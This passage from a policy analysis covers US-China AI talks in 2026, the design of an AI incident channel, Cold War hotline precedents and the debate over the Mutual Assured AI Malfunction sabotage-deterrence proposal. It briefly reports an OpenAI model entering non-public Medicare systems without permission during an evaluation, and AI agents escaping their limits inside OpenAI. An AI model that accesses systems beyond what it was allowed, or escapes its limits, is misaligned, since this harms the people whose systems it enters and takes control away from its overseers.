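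*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the results of the talks as modest and the Lima statement as the most significant of them. It summarises the statement as an agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems, but the presidents referred only to the decision to use the weapons. AI could still warn of an attack, pick targets or advise a president, and any of these might influence a decision that a human formally takes. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check even this narrower promise.

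### A dialogue run by trade officials

Official talks on AI did not resume for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called the gap remarkable given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which the White House published on 17 May, reported a shared wish for "strategic stability". The announcement about AI came from Beijing two days later, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question at a daily briefing. He said that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, topics or participants.

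Trade negotiators took up the idea in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and Bessent told reporters that they had focused on trade and AI (The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). China's foreign ministry, which had led in Geneva, seemed to have stepped back. When a journalist asked on 8 October when the next session would take place and who would attend, the ministry's spokeswoman suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to the news site Wallstreetcn.

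One clear advantage of the change is that Bessent and He meet often, so the AI talks are less likely to lapse for lack of a meeting. But the same officials are also bargaining over tariffs, minerals and chips, and either government could use AI safety as something to trade.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the presidents approved a permanent dialogue and an incident channel. The White House published its text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), cited here as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own text as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

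| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
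| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that negotiators almost certainly worked from a shared draft. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government kept calling it AI in its own text. American officials also use "super intelligence" in its narrower sense, so the two governments could disagree about which accidents they have promised to report.

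According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details and the summit as lacking major breakthroughs. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts might make the new stability more durable.

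### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said Washington wanted to use the dialogue to exchange methods with Beijing for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Chinese summary of the September agreement mentions the incident channel but not model testing or human judgment.

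Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an important agreement on military AI. His remarks, reported at length in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describe at least two different agreements. He said in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the second would apply only to the order that starts an operation, after which a commander could leave individual strikes to software.

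The Chinese account confirms neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the two presidents, and does not mention military decisions. The only joint decision it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Beijing could therefore reject Bessent's description without contradicting its own account.

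BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase is also missing from Xinhua's account, and BigGo Finance mostly repackages other outlets' news, so its report is weak evidence of a deal. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

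The Lima statement of 2024 covered much less than Bessent's agreement would, but both governments published it, so its existence is not in doubt. For Shenzhen, the only evidence is a television interview with Bessent, an American official. Xi may well have said something close to what Bessent reported, but other governments have little reason to rely on it until China publishes it.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. Two days before the presidents met, neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, a caption above an essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the session had taken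 place, or published any result. Officials may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the session, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, or the session may have been delayed.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects that meeting to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Neither government has publicly promised an AI agreement there.

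### What an incident channel needs

The channel is meant for when one country's AI system does something alarming and the other country must quickly decide, with little information, whether it is under attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two governments share no criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no understanding of how to respond. Without these, either government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

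Experts had suggested such a channel for AI some years earlier. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop in 2023 that produced a list of six confidence-building measures:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- published descriptions of models and their limits
- labels that trace AI-made content to its source
- joint testing and crisis exercises
- sharing datasets and evaluations

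Puscas's survey for UNIDIR offered governments a broader list of measures than the workshop's, including promises to refrain from certain uses of AI. Washington and Beijing have chosen from the easier measures on both lists. The channel would combine the first two of the workshop's measures, and the exchange on testing that Bessent hoped for would be part of the last. All of these measures involve sharing information, and none restricts what either country may build.

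A working incident channel needs a definition of the events that call for a message. Each government needs an office that sends messages and one that receives them, at any hour. The two sides must also agree on what a message contains and what each does afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union settled most of these questions for nuclear accidents in an agreement of September 1971.

| Part of the channel | US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | US–China AI channel, early December 2026 |
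|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war | A "serious" incident, with no public definition |
| Sender | The government that owns the weapon | The government whose country's model caused the incident; no named office |
| Recipient | The other government, mainly over the hotline if the matter is urgent | The other government; no named office |
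| Content | Notice of the incident, in no set form | Undefined |
| Follow-up | The sender does all it can to make the weapon harmless or destroy it | Undefined |

The hardest part to define for AI is what should trigger a report. A nuclear weapon at risk of going off is very rare and easy to recognise, whereas AI systems often behave in unintended ways, mostly without consequence. If the threshold is too low, the channel fills with trivial reports that nobody reads, and if it is too high, the first message arrives only after a crisis is under way.

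Chinese commentators close to the government have noticed the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November session should first settle what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. It said the session should then decide which incidents governments must report, how soon and in what detail, and what happens if they fail to. It added that without reports there is no record of past cases from which to see how the risks are changing. It cited people involved in the Chinese side of the talks, who said there had been too little time in September to settle specifics.

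One model for the offices is the 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia, which set up three levels of contact for cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data, their nuclear risk reduction centres would pass formal questions at any hour, and the White House and the Kremlin would have a direct voice line for a crisis. A similar arrangement for AI would let engineers deal with most incidents before ministers had to interpret them. It would also require each government to choose which agency speaks for it on AI, and the shift from diplomats to trade officials since 2024 suggests that neither has settled this.

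### The Medicare breach as a test case

A 2026 incident shows where the gaps would matter. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

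A channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia, which is not part of it. But suppose the same model had entered a Chinese health database when the channel was already running.

Whether anyone would send a message depends on the definition of a serious incident. This one might not qualify under a definition based on harm, since the model apparently took no patient data, but it surely would under one based on behaviour, because an AI system under test had got into a foreign government's computers without permission. A definition based on behaviour would be more useful, since it would catch failures before they did much damage, but it would also oblige companies to report many embarrassing events that hurt nobody.

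OpenAI would know about the breach before the US government did. The channel connects governments, so Washington could not send anything until the company had noticed the breach, understood it and reported it. In the Australian case, the affected government heard nothing for about three months, and a hotline that works in minutes is of little use when reporting takes that long.

The message would then need enough detail to be believed. Chinese officials would want to know which systems the model had entered, when, what it had copied and whether it had stopped. They might also ask how it got in. An honest answer would help Chinese engineers fix the vulnerability, but it would also reveal something about the model's hacking ability, which OpenAI and the Pentagon might prefer to keep secret. This is a small version of the trade-off between proof and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe for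 weapons inspections.

Afterwards, Beijing might expect OpenAI to suspend the exercise, or ask to question the engineers. Nothing in the published texts says whether it could.

### Why early warnings are more believable

A government that had attacked on purpose could also send a message claiming an accident. How much the message reassures the recipient depends on how likely a guilty sender would be to send it. Let p be the chance, in Beijing's view, that the intrusion was deliberate, before any message arrives. Let b be the chance that Washington reports a real accident, and a the chance that it would falsely report an attack as an accident. After a message, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate becomes

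pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

The value of a message reporting an accidental intrusion depends on when it is sent. An attacker has good reason to call an intrusion a mistake once the victim has discovered it, but would rarely draw attention to it before then. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Beijing initially sees a 50% chance that an intrusion is an attack, and Washington reports 90% of real accidents. If an attacker would send a false report 60% of the time after discovery, a late message lowers Beijing's suspicion only to 40%. If an attacker would do so only 5% of the time before discovery, an early message lowers it to about 5%. Other figures would change the size of the gap, but an early message would still lower suspicion more as long as attackers are less likely to send false reports before discovery.

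The same reasoning applies when no message comes. If Washington is known to report 90% of accidents early, Beijing would put the chance that an intrusion it finds by itself was deliberate at about 90%. If companies are so slow that Washington reports only one accident in ten, Beijing learns almost nothing from silence, and its estimate stays near 50%. A reliable channel therefore makes each missed report more dangerous, and the two governments would be unwise to call it reliable before companies on both sides have a firm duty to report.

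### Incidents at sea and unanswered telephones

Supporters of an incident channel often point to the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the American and Soviet navies reached in May 1972. In the late 1960s, their ships and aircraft were harassing each other dangerously. In 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

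The agreement barred captains and pilots from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required them to signal certain manoeuvres in advance. Governments would normally give three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered shipping. After an incident, the navies exchanged reports through their attachés, and officers from both sides met privately every year to review the incidents.

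Dangerous encounters became less frequent but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The annual meetings continued through most of the bad years of the relationship, partly because naval officers ran them and seldom sought publicity.

The agreement did not limit ships, and it needed no inspectors because an officer on the bridge could see whether a Soviet gun was pointing at the ship. In an AI incident, by contrast, a country may detect an intrusion but be unable to tell whether a person ordered it, which model did it or which laboratory was responsible.

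The AI channel also lacks the most important part of the 1972 agreement, its rules of conduct. The navies had those rules first and exchanged reports about breaches. Washington and Beijing plan to exchange reports without having agreed what laboratories should avoid doing. A comparable rule might require companies to cut a model off from the internet while they train it or test its hacking skills. In an essay in Caixin, Abiri similarly suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

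China's record with hotlines is a more worrying precedent. The two countries set up a presidential hotline in 1998, but after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's calls for about a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would talk to them. The two defence ministries opened their own line in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked that same day for a call between the defence ministers. China declined, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

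Beijing also suspends contacts to show displeasure. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, it cancelled several military talks and broke off the climate dialogue. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to the island. If Geopolitechs is right that Beijing saw the Geneva talks on AI much as it saw the climate dialogue, it may well suspend the new AI talks in the same way.

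The silence seems to have two causes. Chinese officers rarely have authority to say anything in a crisis until the party leadership has decided on a position, which takes time. Some Chinese strategists also distrust the purpose of hotlines. American officials report hearing the argument that hotlines would encourage the American military to take more risks near China's coast, the way a seat belt encourages a reckless driver to speed.

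The second objection applies less strongly to AI. An AI system that escapes from a laboratory is no use to either government as a show of force, and Chinese companies' models could cause the next incident. The problem of authority would remain, but it would be less serious if engineers handled the first message and could confirm facts without political approval. Frequent use would also help. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline send each other test messages every hour, so they know the line works and somebody is reading.

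### Are the talks worth having?

Opponents of talks with China have two main arguments, and the first is that China will cheat. Their best example is a September 2015 agreement that also began with a summit, a dialogue and a hotline. Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. Security researchers saw Chinese intrusions into American companies fall, though the decline had started before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its promise. Opponents infer that Beijing makes promises to get through a difficult period and drops them later.

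The second argument is that China will demand chips in return for a safety agreement. American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and Beijing has wanted the controls relaxed since before the Geneva talks. An American president who badly wanted an agreement might agree to this. The United States would then have given up an advantage for promises it could not check, and China could build more capable AI. Trade officials run the dialogue on both sides, which makes such a bargain easier to arrange.

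Supporters mostly answer that the talks should stay small enough that distrust doesn't matter. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but accepted that distrust could slow even these. Brookings held a public discussion of practical steps in October, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

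In 2024, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that concern about dangerous AI was growing among Chinese scientists and officials, although it remained tied to competition with the United States. If the concern is sincere, China has its own reasons to want to hear about accidents. Paul Scharre of CNAS and his co-author Lamberth found that states keep agreements mainly because they fear retaliation. If that is right, cooperation does not require Americans to trust Chinese promises.

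Cheating is a much stronger objection to a treaty than to an incident channel. A country that secretly broke a limit on training runs might gain a decisive lead, whereas one that failed to report an accident would gain little and leave its rival no worse informed than it is today. The 2015 agreement also differs from an incident channel in this respect, because China had a great deal to gain from stealing trade secrets. The main danger of the channel is false reassurance, either because a government believes a lie or because politicians cite the channel as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

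The worry about chips is more serious, but by late November the two governments had not struck the bargain that sceptics fear. The Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, and the new rules covered chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips among the disputes the summit left open. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese firms were ordering few of them while they developed their own. If that is true, looser controls on chips of that class are worth less to Beijing than before.

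## Threats of sabotage as a road to agreement: the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal

An incident channel helps governments deal with accidents, but not with the fear that a rival's AI project will work as planned. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggested that great powers handle this fear by threatening to sabotage any project that races towards superintelligence. It called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time.

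Under MAIM, fear of sabotage would restrain states from the start, and inspections and agreements would come later.

### The argument

The proposal rests on three premises.

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival. It could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI instead, its rivals would be in just as much danger.
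2. Rivals can disrupt such a project. Leading AI depends on huge, expensive data centres that are hard to hide or defend. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.
3. A state that expects its rivals to disrupt its project has little reason to race.

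If all three hold, each great power is deterred from trying to win outright, and superintelligence is postponed without a treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist, and deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. But they also recommend steps to keep the standoff stable, so their proposal is a policy as well as a forecast.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two and puts numbers on the forecast, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Together,

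0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how somebody can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay for the RAND Corporation, Mazarr reported that most Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual, with no moment of serious disadvantage approaching. The tone in China has since become more anxious. By September, according to Gunitsky (2026) in *We're all going to die?*, China's minister of state security had written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. The Qiushi essay on AI escaping human control followed in November. Neither text expresses the belief that an American lead would end China's independence, which is the subject of Delaney's first estimate.

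### From spying to inspection

The proposed development begins with what intelligence agencies already do. Each state spies on its rivals' AI projects and prepares ways to disrupt them.

Governments would then say which projects they consider intolerable and describe a ladder of escalation, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. If everyone knows the ladder, a state that suffers a limited cyberattack is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but they still want large data centres built far from cities.

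They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Their precedent is the 1972 ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable.

The next step is inspection. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to prove that a data centre runs only ordinary consumer services, and its rivals can use the threat of sabotage to demand access. One speculative idea is to let an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the facility is complying, which would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proving compliance and keeping secrets. States could eventually add shared off-switches.

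In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that governments will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades. In a calmer period, they suggest, the great powers could develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

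The proposal puts verification before a treaty, as seismologists did with the nuclear test ban, but the seismologists worked together without threatening anyone. Here, a rival that learns a data centre's location and purpose also learns what to attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states refuse inspectors because of this danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to remain exposed to attack, so each must trust its rivals to attack only for the reasons they have announced.

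### Automated AI research as a red line

The main red line in the proposal is fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". In a recursion, a large population of AI systems would design the next generation by themselves, whereas in ordinary AI-assisted research people decide what to investigate and use AI to help.

They give the example of a company that builds an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the company would get through a decade of AI development in a year. That could turn a lead of a few months into a lasting monopoly. It could also produce systems that nobody understands, because safeguards designed for one generation might fail on the next before anyone had tested them.

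It is hard to say when this activity has begun. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis expects AI to speed up research smoothly, which would let a state approach the line in steps too small to justify a response. A laboratory might first automate its programming, then its experiments, and then the choice of experiments. If a manager still approved the plan each week without really understanding it, it would be unclear whether the research was fully automated. Models that are better at programming are also likely to be better at AI research, so a company could come close to the line unintentionally.

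Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat by bringing down the American power grid. Much of the law also relies on deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". But they agree that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI", or human-level AI, would give the rival very little information. States would start with a somewhat ambiguous line and make it clearer through continuing talks. If the talks failed, the first mild acts of sabotage would signal that a state had gone too far.

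I find this defence only partly convincing. When a power grid fails, everybody knows it, and the ambiguity is about how the victim will respond, which can make a state cautious. With automated research, a rival may be unsure whether the forbidden activity has happened at all, which also makes it easier to accuse an innocent state.

### Could a rival see it in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would often misjudge each other's progress. A false alarm might lead to an attack on a harmless project. For example, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake the stockpiling for a race to superintelligence. A missed warning might let one country win before anyone responded.

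Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its leading American competitors, and senior American policymakers said it surprised them.

Another problem is that spies might not learn of superintelligence until too late if automated research led to it within days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this would take months or years. They add that if those projections are wrong, governments could set an earlier red line, which the same inspections could help to enforce.

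Arnold also thinks that threats of sabotage would make it harder for rivals to judge each other's progress. A state that expects sabotage has strong reason to tighten security and spread false reports that it is behind. It would also find it hard to tolerate a rival's spies, because agents who can measure a project's progress can often steal its secrets too.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They are partly right, since frightened governments might attack even without a doctrine for it. But a doctrine of acting early makes mistakes more dangerous than a policy of waiting for better evidence would.

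### A threat that only delays

Abecassis accepts that states will act against a rival that is building superintelligence, but doubts that sabotage would deter one determined to build it. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, in which the target expects its project to fail, from deterrence by punishment, in which it expects to suffer more than it gains. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but developers can usually repair the damage, return to an earlier saved version of the model or move the work elsewhere. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have.

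A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose a race costs K and winning it is worth G. Rivals stop the project with probability p, and if they do, they also inflict a punishment P. If a state that holds back simply stays where it is, racing is a bad bet only when

p > (G − K) / (G + P)

If winning is worth a hundred times the cost of the project and there is no extra punishment, rivals must sabotage the project successfully more than 99% of the time to deter a government from pursuing it. If the punishment is as large as the prize, a success rate of about half is enough. These figures are invented, and a lower rate would deter a cautious government. A government that expected its rival to race anyway would be harder to deter, because holding back would leave it worse off.

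Punishment therefore makes the threat much stronger, but it is closer to war because it means attacking targets unrelated to dangerous AI. Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises that simulated a race between the United States and China. Players often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both countries carried on at a slower pace. He has not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in these games, though he stresses that the sample is small.

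He also argues that the proposal is circular, because it uses the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet a government may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could avoid this by threatening something easier to find, but he calls this blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that their approach would be useful even if it failed to stop a rival from racing. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid the harshest responses. Its refusal of all talks and inspections would also reveal how aggressive its intentions were. These benefits are plausible, but they fall well short of the standoff that the original paper describes.

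### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that AI sabotage lacks or may lack them. The table lists their objections alongside the replies of Hendrycks and his co-authors.

| Nuclear deterrence | Objection: AI sabotage is different | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable trigger | Progress towards superintelligence is gradual | Automated research is a recognisable activity, and talks can refine the line |
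| The victim can see an attack coming | A state may hide a project, and outsiders may misjudge its abilities | Projects need large data centres, and most laboratories have weak security |
| The victim knows who attacked | Sabotage may be impossible to trace | The risk of sabotage deters, whoever carries it out |
| The victim's forces survive to strike back | Nobody knows whether they would survive an AI-enabled attack | Sabotage comes beforehand, so it does not depend on retaliation |
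| Retaliation almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail, and a state can rebuild | Delays and protective measures still slow a race |
| The weapons stay under control | AI may escape control | True, and a further reason to stop a reckless project |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think this way about AI | Norms will change as officials grasp the danger |

Hendrycks and Khoja say they meant the comparison with nuclear weapons only as a teaching aid. They liken MAIM more closely to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which try to prevent a capability rather than retaliate after its use. This answers some objections, especially those about retaliation.

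The proposal's answer on attribution creates a new difficulty, because early sabotage is also meant to warn a rival that it has gone too far. If engineers find a fault in a training run and can't tell who caused it, or whether anyone did, they learn nothing about another country's red lines. Training often goes wrong by itself, so a laboratory might even blame a foreign government for an ordinary failure.

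### A hair trigger

Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that it might lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would study the other's research with near paranoia, unsure when the critical moment had arrived.

The proposal's own first premise explains the danger. Let L be what a state expects to lose if its rival gains a monopoly, and C the expected cost of an attack that prevents it, including retaliation. The state has reason to attack once its suspicion s, the chance it gives to an approaching monopoly, satisfies

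s > C / L

If a government thinks losing the race to superintelligence would be fifty times worse than the consequences of attacking a rival's project, a 2% suspicion that the rival will win is enough to justify an attack. Governments therefore need less evidence to attack the more seriously they take superintelligence.

States may also hesitate too long before sabotaging a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that an American AI monopoly was less frightening than nuclear war. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme but never did, although it was far stronger than China.

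The same threat can be both not credible and hair-trigger, because each description may fit a different government, or the same government in different weeks. If Washington thinks C is high and Beijing thinks it is low, Washington may ignore a threat that Beijing intends to carry out.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for complete dominance is the aggressive act, and that threatening sabotage in response is a form of self-defence. They believe that a clear escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections would make escalation less likely than in an unregulated race. This comparison supports their argument if the great powers are heading for a sudden contest over who controls the world.

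Mazarr doubts that they are. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, with no single moment when one country can impose its will. He recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own projects harder to destroy. If automated research does turn a small lead into a large one within months, the country that is behind would have little more than that promise to protect it.

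### A data centre seen from space

One of the best public tests of how much outsiders can learn about a rival's AI concerns a data center that Huawei, China's main developer of AI chips, has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power without going there.

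AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the researchers bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. One part of the site had too few for powerful AI chips, so they left it out. The cooling equipment on four other buildings could support about 286 megawatts of computing hardware. Three of the four seemed to be working, based on signs such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured smears that moving fans leave in satellite images.

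The researchers then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the chips had as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI computing power. That is about 7% of the computing power of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The estimate's 90% range is wide, running from 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows that the estimate also draws on company disclosures, a local government announcement and a reported figure for how full the racks are. If Chinese authorities stopped publishing such details, the range would probably widen.

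For early warning, though, even a rough estimate may be enough. Land clearing for the large data centre at Horinger began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, so a rival would have had about twenty months' notice. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), another Epoch AI estimate, puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Washington can therefore be fairly confident that China has no hidden lead in hardware.

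It is much harder to see what computing power is used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a requirement that sellers identify their customers. Fully automated AI research could begin in an existing data centre, and the cooling would look the same as it does for a chatbot.

The most advanced models are also inside the companies that build them. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders learn about such systems slowly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2026), an update on the book of that name, recounts that AI agents began escaping their limits inside OpenAI in May 2026. The company disclosed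 this only at the end of July, and a fuller account followed in August.

Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner, since they can recruit employees and break into company networks. But a delay of two or three months would be serious if automated research took only months to produce a decisive lead.

Outsiders can therefore easily see data centres being built, but they have trouble detecting the activity that the proposal forbids. Abecassis would move the red line to something easier to observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That would give rivals far more time to respond, but it would also forbid activities that governments now regard as normal business and delay many of AI's benefits.

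### Agreement or concealment

A state under threat can try to reassure its rivals or hide its work, and states with nuclear programmes have done both. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq went on to build the secret nuclear programme that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War. Historians disagree about how much the bombing contributed to Iraq's decision to build it.

Hendrycks and Khoja use Iran as their comparison. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain while it faced the possibility of attack. In 2015, after years of sabotage and sanctions, it accepted limits and extensive inspections under an agreement that offered relief from sanctions as well as a way to avoid attack. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. A threatened state has little reason to accept inspections unless it expects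 to be safer afterwards.

Evidence that threats were leading to an AI treaty would have to include a government changing its behaviour after a threat in a way that other motives could not easily explain. For example, it might admit foreign experts to a data centre it had kept closed, or ask its rival to clarify a red line and then tell its companies not to cross it. Evidence of concealment would include buried or scattered facilities that made no commercial sense, less published information about chips and power, and stricter secrecy after each suspected act of sabotage. Scattered data centres alone would prove little, because companies also spread them out to find enough electricity.

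By early December 2026 there was little sign that threats of sabotage were leading to agreement. Neither the United States nor China seems to have publicly named automated AI research as a red line or threatened to sabotage a project that crosses it. Their dialogue and incident channel came out of summits and trade talks, and no threat of sabotage is known to have prompted them.

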